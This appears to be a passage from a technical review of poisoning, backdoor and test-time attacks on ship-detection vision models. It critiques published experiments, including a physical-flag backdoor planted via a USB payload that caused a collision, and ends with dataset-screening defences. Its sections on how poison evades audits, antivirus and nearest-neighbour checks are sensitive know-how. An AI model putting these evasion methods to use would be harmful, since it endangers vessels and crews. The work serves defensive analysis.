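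The paper's tables don't include the number of poisoned images. The scenario requires one poisoned image per frame, which would mean 168 for the shorter clip. That is 0.09 per cent of the number of objects in SMD-Plus, almost exactly what the threat model above allows.

The tables also contain no results from a cleanly trained model on the same 168 frames. According to the abstract, Lee and Lee trained the model "with both clean and poisoned data", which probably means a single model trained on a mixture. The missing comparison is a serious gap, because a clean model might have made the same mistake. Boats and ferries are easy to confuse, and the student volunteers who labelled the original dataset mixed them up. Lee and Lee report a precision of 0.833 for ferries, so one in six of the detector's "ferry" boxes was wrong. Recall for boats was 0.886, so the detector missed or misnamed about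 one boat in nine.

The 168 failures in 168 frames are closer to one trial than to 168. The frames last less than six seconds at 30 frames a second and probably show the same boat from nearly the same angle, so a model that misreads the first frame will probably misread the rest. If the frames were independent and each had a one-in-nine chance of failing, the chance of all of them failing would be practically zero, but that calculation overstates the evidence when the frames are so similar. The same applies to the 528 frames that the detector handled well.

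Two details of the paper make it harder to attribute the results to the poison. As described under the threat model, Lee and Lee's steps should make the model classify a ferry as a boat, but they report boats classified as ferries. The paper's summary of the algorithm also doesn't match Poison Frogs, which moves an image towards a target in feature space and doesn't need to retrain the model. The summary describes a bilevel attack, which calculates how each poisoned pixel would change the trained parameters. That calculation needs the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a network with millions of parameters, the matrix has trillions of entries, so an attacker would have to approximate it. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to find out which method Lee and Lee used.

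The poison may well have worked. Without a clean model to compare with, though, the published numbers show only that a detector with a good overall score misnamed one short scene from beginning to end. That is still useful to a developer, because it holds whatever the cause was: an mAP of 0.858 didn't reveal the failure. Lee and Lee themselves describe the conditions of the experiment as limited. (Clean-label poisoning of ship detectors is also the subject of Ingle, Patil and Pawale (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Autonomous Ships Navigation Using K-Means Clustering and CAM*.)

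### The Plymouth backdoor trial

Walter and colleagues tested a backdoor on the water, using a printed trigger and a moving vessel. They assumed that the attacker could get into the developer's computer. The attack began with a USB device that imitates a keyboard and runs a malicious program when plugged in. The program searched for training data in the common YOLO format, pasted a coloured pattern onto images, and changed the labels and bounding boxes to match. It could vary the pattern's size, position, angle and transparency. Most of the antivirus software they tried did not detect the program, which behaves little like ordinary malware.

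The team then trained a YOLOv8 model on the poisoned data and ran it on an uncrewed vessel. The model detected other vessels normally until the trigger, a multicoloured flag, came into view. It then immediately misclassified the vessel carrying the flag, even from what Walter and colleagues call a significant distance. In the controlled test, the uncrewed vessel crashed into the one carrying the flag.

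The riskier tests used Yellow Tin, which ran the same vision model as the Bauza but was much smaller, and a person controlled the throttle throughout. The collision therefore shows that the avoidance system failed to react to the vessel ahead, but not how the Bauza would have behaved at its own speed and weight.

The crash also depended on how the software used the label. Changing "vessel" to "ferry" would have made no difference on the Bauza, which stops for any object. The poisoned model gave the vessel a class called "trigger", which the paper describes as undetected. Apparently the avoidance system ignored that class, so changing the label effectively hid the vessel. This is probably easier for a model to learn than what the pirates need. The model had to recognise a bright flag as a separate object and stop reporting the vessel behind it, whereas the pirates need it to mistake one small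 boat for a member of an existing class. A developer who read the list of class names might also notice the extra one.

The trial has a clear advantage over Lee and Lee's experiment because the team tested the same poisoned model on a vessel with and without the flag. The model classified the vessel correctly without the flag, so an ordinary weakness at recognising that vessel can't explain the error. A clean model would presumably have no "trigger" class, which also suggests that the training data caused the error.

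Conditions at sea changed how well the attack worked:

- The model detected the trigger more steadily when the light came from behind the uncrewed vessel.
- Bright panels worked from further away than duller ones, including some in marine camouflage.
- The panels ranged from an A4 sheet to a PVC sheet of 2 by 1 metres, and the larger ones worked at longer range.
- Salt and water droplets on the camera housing weakened the attack, but also made the model worse at classifying ordinary vessels.

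The team reported all of these observations without numbers and left it to later work to measure the effects of panel size, print material, sun position, sea state and reflections. They also didn't report the poison rate, number of approaches, success rate or range in metres. Their account shows that a physical backdoor can work at sea for an attacker with access to the stored data, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often such a backdoor would work or how little poison it would take.

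### A mug as a trigger

Liu and colleagues report numbers, but for everyday photographs. They attacked DETR, a detector built on the transformer, a network design that relates every part of an image to every other part. They trained it on COCO, which has about 118,000 training images and 80 object classes. Their attack, DETOUR, uses a mug as the trigger because a camera can pick up a real object more reliably than a faint pattern, and a mug doesn't look out of place.

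They first measured what happens when the attacker always pastes the trigger in the same place during training. The table shows their results for BadNets, with a trigger of 50 by 50 pixels in images of 640 by 640 pixels. They tested two variants of each fault. A clean model had an mAP(0.5) of 72.2 per cent.

| Fault | mAP(0.5) on clean images | Success with the trigger in its usual place | Average success over many places |
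|---|---|---|---|
| Changed class | 69.3% and 70.5% | 85% for both | 7% and 4% |
| Invented object | 71.5% and 72.4% | 100% for both | 58% and 27% |
| Hidden object | 71.1% and 71.3% | 100% and 97% | 10% and 16% |

A success rate of 85 per cent falls to less than 10 per cent when the trigger appears elsewhere in the picture. Few attackers at sea could control where in the frame their boat appears, so the last column matters more for them. The clean scores fall by three points at most, which a developer would struggle to distinguish from the normal difference between two training runs.

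Changing the trigger's size similarly weakened the attack. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues trained a model with a 50-pixel trigger and then resized it. The attack's success rate was 87 per cent at the original size, about 70 per cent when they doubled the trigger to 100 pixels, and below 10 per cent when they shrank it to 10. Training with the trigger in two positions raised the average success rate over the whole image from 5.9 per cent to between 17 and 47 per cent, depending on the positions.

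DETOUR extends this approach. Liu and colleagues photographed the mug from many angles, then pasted a randomly chosen view into each poisoned image at a random position and, within limits, a random size. The model then learns to associate the mug with the fault across angles, sizes and positions. They report that the attack was 36.62 per cent more effective in the usual test and 70.81 per cent more effective when averaged over many positions.

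The first of these gains, 36.62 per cent, cannot be a gain over BadNets alone, because BadNets already succeeds in 94 per cent of cases on average over the six variants when the trigger is in its usual place. The comparison must include weaker attacks, such as one that blends a pattern into the image and changed objects' classes in only 15 and 23 per cent of cases. The second gain is more relevant to a camera on a moving ship. If it means percentage points above BadNets, which averages 21 per cent over all positions and variants, DETOUR would succeed about nine times in ten.

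It would also explain why the Plymouth backdoor worked on the water, since the team's program could vary the size, angle and position of its pattern in much the same way.

DETOUR requires far more access than the criminal group in the threat model has. The attacker trains the model and then publishes it for others to download. Liu and colleagues poisoned roughly 35,000 images (30 per cent) to change classes and 83,000 (70 per cent) to hide objects. These rates are hundreds of times the 0.1 per cent that the threat model allows, but the attacker can use them without being noticed because nobody else sees the training set. For a ship developer, DETOUR is therefore mainly a warning about pretrained weights from an unknown publisher.

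### Clothes, cars and lidar

Testing physical triggers properly requires photographing them in many real scenes, which takes a lot of work. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* describes a collection of about 11,800 images and video frames in which ordinary T-shirts and hats act as triggers that hide things from a detector. At sea, the trigger might be a sail of a certain colour or a common type of flag. It would look like normal equipment, and an investigator might never connect it with the error.

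Self-driving cars often use lidar as well as cameras. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) attacks detectors that find objects in lidar's three-dimensional measurements. Earlier attacks on these detectors concentrated on making objects disappear or distorting their boxes, and they typically required the attacker to know the model or change the labels. *Mirage* requires neither. The attacker adds a few correctly labelled samples, and the detector learns to connect a trigger with the attacker's chosen error.

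Mirage matters for ships because lidar is one of the sensors that could reveal a camera's mistake, and a lidar detector trained on outside data can also be poisoned. Fooling both would still be hard, because the attacker would have to poison two training sets and display a trigger that both sensors can detect. Plain radar or lidar ranging avoids the problem because it can show that an object is 200 metres away and closing without using a trained model.

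A pirate might also prefer an attack without a trigger, which must make the model misidentify the boat from many angles. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) addresses this case and finds a weakness in gradient matching, which compares only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths. A poison whose gradient is nearly zero but points in exactly the right direction gets a perfect score but barely changes the parameters. The improved method matches both direction and length, and it did better than the other methods in the comparison.

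### Distance, glare and small boats

Distance is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and an encounter at sea. An object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers about fw/d pixels. With the camera described above, where f is 554, the largest Plymouth panel would appear as follows:

| Distance to a panel 2 metres wide | Apparent width |
|---|---|
| 22 m | 50 pixels |
| 111 m | 10 pixels |
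| 500 m | 2 pixels |

A backdoor that behaved like the one in Liu and colleagues' resizing test would work well at 22 metres and mostly fail beyond 111 metres. Poisoning with triggers of many sizes would extend the range, but only to a point, because Liu and colleagues note that detectors shrink the image as they process it and tend to lose very small triggers. A camera with three times the resolution would triple these distances if the detector processed the image at full resolution.

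Suppose the boat is 10 metres long and approaches at an angle that shows its full length. It covers 10 pixels at 554 metres, so the detector might first find it there. At 20 knots, the boat takes 43 seconds to get from 554 to 111 metres. The ship would classify the boat correctly many times before the panel took effect, and a system that tracks objects over time could flag the sudden change of label. An attacker could avoid this with a larger trigger, such as a coloured sail or a distinctive paint scheme on the whole hull, or with poison that targets the boat's own appearance.

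The Plymouth trial found that glare, spray and salt hamper the attacker as well as the ship, but they also make an attack harder to notice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* that detectors for uncrewed surface craft are often susceptible to blur, noise, bad weather and partly hidden objects. Distant boats and buoys are hard to detect even in good conditions, and *Visual perception for long distance and small target detection* presents a detector redesigned for them, which raised mAP(0.5) by 5.1 per cent. When a model misses a small boat in low sun, the developer can blame the light or the boat's size and is unlikely to look for poisoning.

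The road and everyday-object studies are a weak guide to how much poison a ship detector would tolerate. COCO's scenes are far more varied than those in SMD-Plus, so one poisoned clip in SMD-Plus could have more influence than the same share of COCO. The network also matters. Liu and colleagues chose DETR partly because it processes the whole image at once. In a YOLO model, a trigger's effect may spread less far from its trained position.

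Because few ship datasets are public, researchers often use the Singapore dataset or its corrected version. An attacker can therefore make a reasonable guess at what a developer used and train a surrogate on it. A fault in such a popular dataset could also affect many developers. But SMD-Plus is public and YOLOv5 is free, so researchers could repeat Lee and Lee's test with a clean model as a control, which would take one extra training run.

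## Checking what a reported accuracy drop measures

Lee and Lee's experiment had no clean model for comparison, which is easy to overlook because 168 failures in 168 frames looks like a complete result. Some other ship studies describe poisoning but measure a test-time attack. A developer who misreads such a figure may spend the budget on screening training images when the weakness is in the finished model, or the other way round.

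### Questions to ask about a figure

Suppose a paper claims that an attack "reduced accuracy by 20 per cent" and the clean model scored 90 per cent. If the authors mean percentage points, the attacked model scores 70 per cent. If they mean a relative change, it scores 72. If the figure covers only ferries, which make up 2 per cent of the objects in SMD-Plus, a loss of 20 points lowers overall accuracy by just 0.4 points. The methods section and the tables usually settle which one it is:

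1. Did the attacker change the pixels before training or after? Check which part of the dataset went into the attack software. If it was the test set, the figure describes a test-time attack, whatever the abstract calls it.
2. Did the researchers retrain the model on the altered images? A poisoning result needs a new training run for every poisoned dataset.
3. What did the clean model score on the same test images?
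4. How large was ε, and on what scale? An "ε = 0.1" on the 0-to-1 scale allows changes about three times as large as a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A poisoning study should also give the poison rate.
5. Does the figure cover all classes or one, and how many objects and clips lie behind it?
6. Is the drop in percentage points or relative to the clean score?
7. What was the control?

A small grid helps with the questions about stage and retraining. Every claimed drop compares two of its cells.

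| | Tested on unaltered images | Tested on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on clean data | Baseline | Test-time attack |
| Model trained on poisoned data | Indiscriminate or targeted poisoning | Backdoor, or an attack that makes the model fragile |

The right control depends on the type of attack. For a test-time attack, it is random noise of the same size, made by adding or subtracting ε at random from each pixel. Any drop in accuracy beyond what this noise causes is due to the attack's choice of direction. For poisoning, the control is a second model trained with the same settings on the same images, but with the unaltered originals in place of the poisons. It's worth training several of each model, since two runs on identical data rarely score the same. A backdoor test also needs a clean model tested on images containing the trigger, because a bright flag might confuse any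 detector.

### A test-time result described as poisoning

Lee and Lee (2023) attacked a ship detector with four methods at five budgets in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks for Enhanced Cybersecurity*. The paper appeared in April 2023 in the *Journal of Marine Science and Engineering* (volume 11, issue 5, article 947). It is easy to confuse with their paper on the piracy scenario, which appeared shortly afterward.

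In the abstract, they write that an adversarial attack "involves manipulating the training data of a model", and in the introduction, they say they used altered images as training data. Their scenario is consistent with this, since an attacker distributes the images and a developer trains on them, mistaking the changes for camera noise.

The experiment itself was different. Lee and Lee trained YOLOv5s, a small version of the network, on SMD-Plus, with 80 per cent of the samples for training and 20 per cent for testing. They then ran the attack software on the test images and fed the results to the trained model. The six networks, four methods and five budgets produced 120 altered datasets, so a poisoning experiment would have needed 120 further training runs. They describe only one trained model, with a clean accuracy of 89.6 per cent. All the reported drops therefore belong in the top row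 of the grid, as test-time results. (Their code is public, so anyone who doubts this can check.)

They computed the changes on six pretrained classifiers, from the old and simple AlexNet to the newer EfficientNetv2s, instead of using the detector's own gradients. They relied on the changes transferring to the detector, YOLOv5s. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the six classifiers, in per cent.

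| ε (0 to 1) | ε (0 to 255) | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 82.7–87.3 | 82.2–86.1 | 81.1–84.5 | 80.9–83.8 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 56.8–81.0 | 73.6–79.1 | 76.1–83.7 | 71.1–77.6 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 35.5–61.2 | 64.9–75.0 | 69.1–76.8 | 60.8–72.8 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 3.7–41.7 | 61.5–72.1 | 61.1–73.1 | 60.0–73.1 |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 0.9–13.2 | 60.1–71.1 | 43.1–56.5 | 58.7–71.0 |

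The largest reported drops come from budgets that an attacker would struggle to hide. At ε = 0.3, FGSM can shift every pixel value by nearly a third of the full range. Lee and Lee find FGSM's noise easy to see, and they consider changes up to about 0.1 hard to tell from optical noise. Other researchers often use a budget of 8 out of 255, which falls between the first two attacked rows. The detector loses 2.3 to 8.7 points in the first of these rows and 5.9 to 32.8 points in the second.

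The paper reports no control with random noise. This omission matters most in the bottom rows, where the noise is so strong that it would probably make a detector fail whatever the noise's direction. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of the fall to 0.9 per cent is due to FGSM's choice of direction.

It's odd that FGSM did more damage than PGD at every budget except the smallest, since PGD is normally the stronger attack. Part of the answer may be that changes tuned closely to one network transfer less well to another. But the settings also held PGD and BIM back. Lee and Lee gave both methods 20 steps of 0.01, so BIM can't move a pixel by more than 0.2 even where ε allows 0.3. (ε is only a ceiling, and a reader should multiply the steps by the step size to see whether the attack could reach it.)

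According to the published algorithm, BIM should produce identical images at 0.2 and 0.3. But the accuracies differ by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so either the code departs from the algorithm or the measurements vary a little from run to run. Differences of a point or two between cells of this table probably mean nothing.

The baseline accuracy of 89.6 per cent may also be too high, because Lee and Lee cut the videos into single frames before dividing them into training and test sets. If they assigned the frames at random, near-identical neighbouring frames ended up in both sets. They also report a single accuracy for all seven classes together. Because vessels dominate SMD-Plus, a detector that scores 65 per cent might still classify most vessels correctly but get every ferry, kayak and buoy wrong.

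The study is decent evidence that image changes prepared on a freely available classifier can harm a ship detector the attacker has never seen. It is not evidence about the scenario in its abstract, and the missing experiment could have shown either benefit or harm. Training on attacked images with correct labels can strengthen a model, as in adversarial training, or ruin its accuracy on clean images, as in targeted adversarial poisoning of nearly the whole training set.

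### Two kinds of table in one paper

Ingle and colleagues propose a clean-label poisoning attack that alters only the image regions that most influence the network's output. K-means clustering groups similar objects, and class activation mapping (CAM) produces a heat map of those regions. For the poisoning experiment, they created the poisoned images with Poison Frogs, the feature collision method, using ResNet50 and an ε of 0.02. They then retrained YOLOv5 on a mixture of clean and poisoned images and tested it on a held-out fifth of SMD-Plus.

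The last two columns below are recalculated from their accuracies.

| Class | Clean accuracy | After poisoning | Change as printed | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | 0.886 | 0.643 | −24.4% | −24.3 | −27.4% |
| Boat | 0.942 | 0.962 | +2.1% | +2.0 | +2.1% |
| Kayak | 0.801 | 0.788 | −1.6% | −1.3 | −1.6% |
| Ferry | 0.846 | 0.849 | +0.3% | +0.3 | +0.4% |

The printed column mixes two measures. The boat and kayak entries are relative changes, while the ferry entry is in percentage points. The raft entry differs from the percentage-point change by a tenth of a point. Expressed as a relative change, the headline loss would be 27.4 per cent.

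This table at least makes the right comparison, between a clean model and a retrained one. Ingle and colleagues say that the poisoned model classified rafts as boats, which would explain why boat accuracy rose. A model that labels more images "boat" will get more real boats right, but its precision for boats will fall.

The researchers' list of classes has boats, vessels and ships, ferries, kayaks, buoys, sailboats and others, but no rafts. A detector trained on those labels can't classify anything as a raft, so they must have added a class or taken the rafts from somewhere else. They also don't report how many rafts they used, so the 24-point drop could have been measured on hundreds of different rafts or on part of one video clip.

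The direction of the attack is also unclear. The paper describes taking base images from frames with barges and target images from frames with boats, which should make the classifier label boats as barges. But it reports in one place that boats were classified as "plaques", and elsewhere that rafts were classified as boats.

A second table, which shows how the attacked model labelled images of each class, gives the same 64.3 per cent accuracy for rafts but differs on everything else. It gives 88.7 per cent for kayaks and 94.9 per cent for ferries, compared with 78.8 and 84.9 per cent in the first table. If the second table is right, the attacked model recognised both classes better than the clean model did. The second table also shows that the attacked model labelled 20.7 per cent of rafts as boats, whereas the text gives 36.1 per cent.

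Ingle and colleagues don't give the number of poisoned images either, so nobody can compare the attack with the 0.1 per cent in the ship's threat model. The raft figure is a hint that poisoning might work on such a detector, but it's too poorly documented to support an estimate of how well it would work.

The paper's other main result is a table of accuracy against ε. Under FGSM, accuracy falls from 0.873 at ε = 0.01 to 0.132 at ε = 0.3, and under the proposed method it falls from 0.831 to 0.614 over the same range. These figures aren't evidence of poisoning, because in the paper's formula for success an altered image goes into the finished model, which is a test-time attack.

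A bigger problem with the table is that all 20 of its accuracies match, to the third decimal, those in Lee and Lee's April paper for images prepared on AlexNet. The column that Ingle and colleagues label as their own K-means and CAM approach contains the earlier paper's figures for PGD. Two separate experiments would practically never agree this closely, especially with different attack methods. Ingle and colleagues don't cite the April paper. Whatever the explanation, readers shouldn't count the table as a second, independent result, and it provides no evidence of how well the K-means and CAM method works.

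Another table in the same paper gives different accuracies for what appear to be the same tests. For FGSM, it gives 52.6 per cent instead of 61.2 at ε = 0.1, and 21.1 per cent instead of 41.7 at ε = 0.2.

Even at face value, the comparison shows that the new method is the weaker attack, since it leaves accuracy at 61 per cent rather than 13. Ingle and colleagues present the "smoother" decline in accuracy as a strength, but the advantage they can claim is stealth. Twenty viewers rated the visibility of the method's changes at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for FGSM.

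### Ship attacks that are clearly test-time

Three other studies are much easier to place, because their authors altered images for a finished model and described the work that way.

Walter and colleagues tried several such attacks on the Bauza's detector. In one, they changed a single pixel, which had fooled classifiers on small images. This worked less well on the Bauza, which they attributed to its relatively high-resolution cameras. They then allowed changes to 50 pixels, with limited success. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32×32 image, while 50 pixels are about 0.01% of a 640×640 image. Both tests limited the number of pixels changed but not how much each could change, so they have no ε to compare with the table above.

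The attack worked better when it changed more of the image. In one example, the detector's confidence in a boat fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, the level at which the collision-avoidance system ignores an object. In another, a patch on a vessel's wheelhouse made the detector miss the vessel altogether. The team added the patch digitally, and rain, waves and poor light had already reduced the detector's confidence in that vessel to 57 per cent. Each example is a single picture, so the two show that the attack is possible but don't measure a drop in accuracy.

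Walter and colleagues also doubt that anyone would use the digital version at sea. The attacker would have to alter the video as it reached the model, at up to 60 frames a second, and anyone with that much access to the vessel could probably take over its controls by simpler means. The same objection applies to the FGSM and PGD figures in the April paper.

The largest ship experiment comes from Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*. TOG (targeted objectness gradient) uses the detector's own loss, and the variant they tested makes a detector detect ships that aren't there. The team trained six YOLO networks on each of seven combinations of three ship datasets, including SMD-Plus, which gave them 42 models. They then used each model to prepare attacks on all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks,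 all with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255.

They measured the loss as

(clean mAP − attacked mAP) / clean mAP

with mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. So their percentages are relative. Attacks prepared on YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 cost the target 10.9 per cent on average, and attacks prepared on the small version of YOLOv3 cost it 8.6 per cent. For a detector with a clean mAP of 0.80 (an invented figure), a loss of 10.9 per cent is 8.7 points and leaves 0.713.

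The average also combines results with and without training data shared between the attacker's model and the target, the condition that matters most to an attacker. Without shared data, the mean loss was only 2.2 to 7.4 per cent, depending on which dataset the attacker had used. With shared data, attacks from YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 caused a mean loss of nearly 13 per cent. A developer who trains only on a popular public dataset therefore makes both test-time and poisoning attacks easier.

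Manasut and colleagues merged all the classes into one, "maritime object", to handle the differences between the datasets. That was sensible for their purpose, but the results don't cover cases where a model mistakes a boat for a ferry. The 1,764 attacks come from only 42 models and three datasets, so they aren't all independent, and the significance tests probably make some of the differences look more certain than they are.

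The results are similar to those of the April paper. In relative terms, its detector's score fell by 2.6 to 9.7 per cent at a budget of about 2.6 out of 255, and by 6.6 to 36.6 per cent at about 12.8. The comparison is rough because one study used accuracy and the other used mAP.

The third study is much smaller. In *A Study of Adversarial AI techniques for Protecting Autonomous Ships*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer classifier on 8,000 ship pictures. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who corrected the Singapore dataset.) The classifier was 74 per cent accurate under FGSM and 70 per cent under BIM. They then added 4,000 attacked images of each kind to the training set and trained again, which raised these figures to 82 and 80 per cent.

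Here the researchers retrained the model on altered images as a defence, so retraining on altered images isn't enough to show that a result measures poisoning. The reader also has to check who chose the images and how they were meant to affect the model.

This Korean study doesn't report accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the size of the original drop is unknown. FGSM would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points if the classifier scored 76 per cent without any attack, but by 24 points if it scored 98 per cent.

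The improvement in accuracy stated in the text, about 70 per cent, doesn't match the table either. Accuracy rose by 8 points for FGSM and 10 for BIM, or 11 and 14 per cent in relative terms. The loss under FGSM did fall by 73 per cent, from 3.02 to 0.82, so perhaps the figure came from there.

The loss under BIM is even stranger, at 0.01 after retraining. If the loss is the usual −ln *p*, each misread image contributes at least 0.69, because the model gave the correct label a probability of at most one half. With 20 per cent of the images misread, the average loss must be at least 0.14. The loss and the accuracy therefore can't both have been measured on the same images, and the 0.01 may come from the training set.

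### How 11 per cent turned into a rate

Figures can also change when one paper cites another. Walter and colleagues write that a 2017 study by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang showed an accuracy reduction of 11 per cent "for every poisoned 3%". A reader planning a defence might conclude that poisoning 6 per cent of the data would reduce accuracy by 22 per cent, and that poisoning 9 per cent would reduce it by 33 per cent.

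The original result, from Steinhardt and colleagues' *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, was a single case in which adding 3 per cent poisoned data to the training set of a simple linear classifier raised its test error from 12 to 23 per cent. Accuracy fell from 88 to 77 per cent, a drop of 11 points, or 12.5 per cent of the original accuracy. If every further 3 per cent of poisoned data removed another 11 points, accuracy would reach zero at a poison rate of 24 per cent, which is unlikely when the attacker controls only a quarter of the data.

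The classifier also worked on text rather than images, sorting film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative ones. Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image datasets as well, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, and found both resistant to their attack with only a simple defence in place. Those two results are more relevant to protecting a vision model than the film-review result that later papers quote.

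Steinhardt and colleagues added poisoned samples to an otherwise intact training set. When Shafahi and colleagues cited the study, they described it as changing 3 per cent of the data. The difference is small at 3 per cent, but an attacker who can only add samples has less power than one who can also overwrite them.

### Ship results by stage of attack

| Stage | Study and test | Reported result | Main gap |
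|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lee and Lee's piracy paper, clean-label poisoning | All 168 frames of one clip misclassified | No clean model tested on the same frames |
| Training | Ingle and colleagues, poisoning table | Raft accuracy 0.886 → 0.643 | No poison count, and "raft" isn't a listed class |
| Training, then a trigger at sea | Walter and colleagues, backdoor | Vessel misread when it showed the flag, followed by a collision | No poison rate or success rate |
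| Test time | Lee and Lee's April paper, four attacks | 89.6% → 80.9–87.3% at ε = 0.01, and 0.9–71.1% at ε = 0.3 | No random-noise control |
| Test time | Ingle and colleagues, ε table | The same 20 accuracies as in the April paper | Not a separate measurement |
| Test time | Walter and colleagues, one pixel and 50 pixels | Weak effect | No accuracy figures |
| Test time | Walter and colleagues, wider changes and a digital patch | One boat and one vessel no longer detected | Single pictures |
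| Test time | Manasut and colleagues, invented ships | Mean relative loss of 8.6–10.9% in mAP(0.5), depending on the attacker's network | One merged class, so no test of naming |
| Test time | Kim and colleagues (2024), FGSM and BIM | 74% and 70% accuracy under attack | No clean accuracy |
| Test time, with a defence | Walter, Barrett and Tam, combined sensors | Loss from patches cut by up to 100%, and from coordinated attacks by up to 35% | Best cases, not averages |

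## Screening and securing an image dataset before training

The published ship experiments don't show how much poison a detector can tolerate, so a developer can't assume that any particular amount is safe. But the developer can make poison harder to insert and easier to trace. The usual order is to record where each image came from, hash the files so later changes can be detected, restrict and log write access, have the labels checked independently, set aside a trusted test set, and then screen the images for poison. Screening comes last because it is the least reliable step and because several screening methods need a clean reference set.

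### Provenance, hashes and access

A provenance record is a table with one row per image. For ship footage, a useful row gives the clip, camera, vessel, date, place and supplier, and everyone who has handled or labelled the file. For a scraped image, it gives the web address and download date. The record makes later findings easier to interpret, though it can't reveal poison by itself. If a screening program flags 30 ferry pictures and 28 of them came from one supplier, the developer knows to investigate that supplier and which other images to remove.

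An image with an accurate provenance record can still be poisoned. For example, an attacker could sail an oddly painted boat past one of the fleet's own cameras, and the record would correctly trace the footage to that camera.

Next, the developer records a cryptographic hash of every image and label file to detect later changes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one pixel value gives a completely different result. The developer saves the list of hashes as a numbered version of the dataset and recalculates them before each training run. A mismatch identifies the changed file. The label files matter as much as the images because the Plymouth team's malicious program altered both.

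A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so a file that was already poisoned will pass later hash checks. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, includes attackers who intercept data during collection. If somebody alters ship footage on its way to shore and the developer hashes it on arrival, the hash will match the altered version. Hashing the files on board would let the developer detect the change. The list of hashes also needs protection, because an attacker who can edit it can replace a file's original hash with the hash of an altered version. The list belongs on separate storage, ideally with a digital signature that shows who approved it.

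Access control limits who can change the dataset files. Walter and colleagues recommend strong passwords, multi-factor authentication, access management and logging for the cloud service that trained the Bauza's model. Most staff need only read access. New images can stay in a separate area until a second person approves them.

These measures don't stop people who have permission to change the dataset. Walter and colleagues suggest that a disgruntled employee might plug in the USB device that delivered their backdoor. The device's commands would run under the account of whoever was logged in, so the log would presumably show a developer editing the dataset as usual. A hash comparison would still reveal the changes if those commands couldn't reach the list of hashes.

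### Label audits

In an independent audit, a second annotator labels a sample of objects without seeing the existing labels, and a third person settles any disagreements. How the developer draws the sample makes a big difference. Suppose a labelling contractor has put the label "ferry" on 200 boats, and the dataset has 3,431 objects with that label, as SMD-Plus does. The false labels make up 5.8 per cent of the class. The chance that 50 random checks within the class find at least one is

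1 − (1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

If the auditor instead draws 50 objects from all 177,698 in the dataset, the chance is about 5 per cent. An audit should therefore sample each class separately, and rare classes more heavily. Even then, if only one ferry were mislabelled, 50 checks would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it.

A false label alone doesn't prove sabotage, as the honest mistakes in the Singapore dataset showed. The pattern of false labels is more informative. Honest mistakes should go in both directions and involve several annotators, so it would be suspicious if one annotator had labeled boats as ferries in a single clip but never ferries as boats.

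An audit works badly against clean-label poison because the labels are correct. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86 per cent of the poisons that had altered pixels and correct labels.

A dataset's list of classes can also lack a correct label for an object. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attacker who labels pictures of something the model has no class for as a known class. The model then learns to put the new object in that class, which could make it classify a foe as a friend. At sea, an attacker might label pictures of a new type of attack drone "boat". SMD-Plus has an "others" class for such objects, but it contains 24,993 of them, and an auditor in a hurry might accept either "boat"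 or "others". A written definition of each class helps the auditor choose between them.

### A trusted test set

The Plymouth attack altered the validation and test data along with the training data, so the developer needs some images that an attacker with access to the main storage can't reach. The safest source is footage recorded and labelled by the developer's own staff. It should come from separate clips, include several different craft in every class, and stay on storage that the training computers can't write to.

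Like any clean test set, it will reveal crude poisoning but usually not a backdoor or a fault that affects only one boat.

Part of the trusted footage can serve as the reference for screening, but it has to be very clean. Han and colleagues cite tests of five defences that compare suspect data with a reference set. All five failed when attackers poisoned less than 1 per cent of the reference, and one did worse than random guessing with a single poisoned image among 100. Some methods also need a very large reference. De-Pois, a screening method from 2021, uses a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the reference is reduced towards 0.5 per cent of the training data.

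### Nearest-neighbour label checks

Deep k-NN flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbours in feature space. With *k* = 5, for example, it would flag an image labelled "ferry" if four of its neighbours were labelled "boat" and one "ferry".

This method suits feature collision because the network places the altered ferry picture among the boats. It should also catch isolated false labels, although Han and colleagues note that it depends on the other labels being right.

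Gradient matching largely gets past Deep k-NN because the attack doesn't need to move an image away from its own class. Han and colleagues poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, and Deep k-NN found only 19 of them. It also found only 34 of 500 feature collision poisons. That attack succeeded in only 15 per cent of trials without any defence, so most of its poisons may never have got close to their target.

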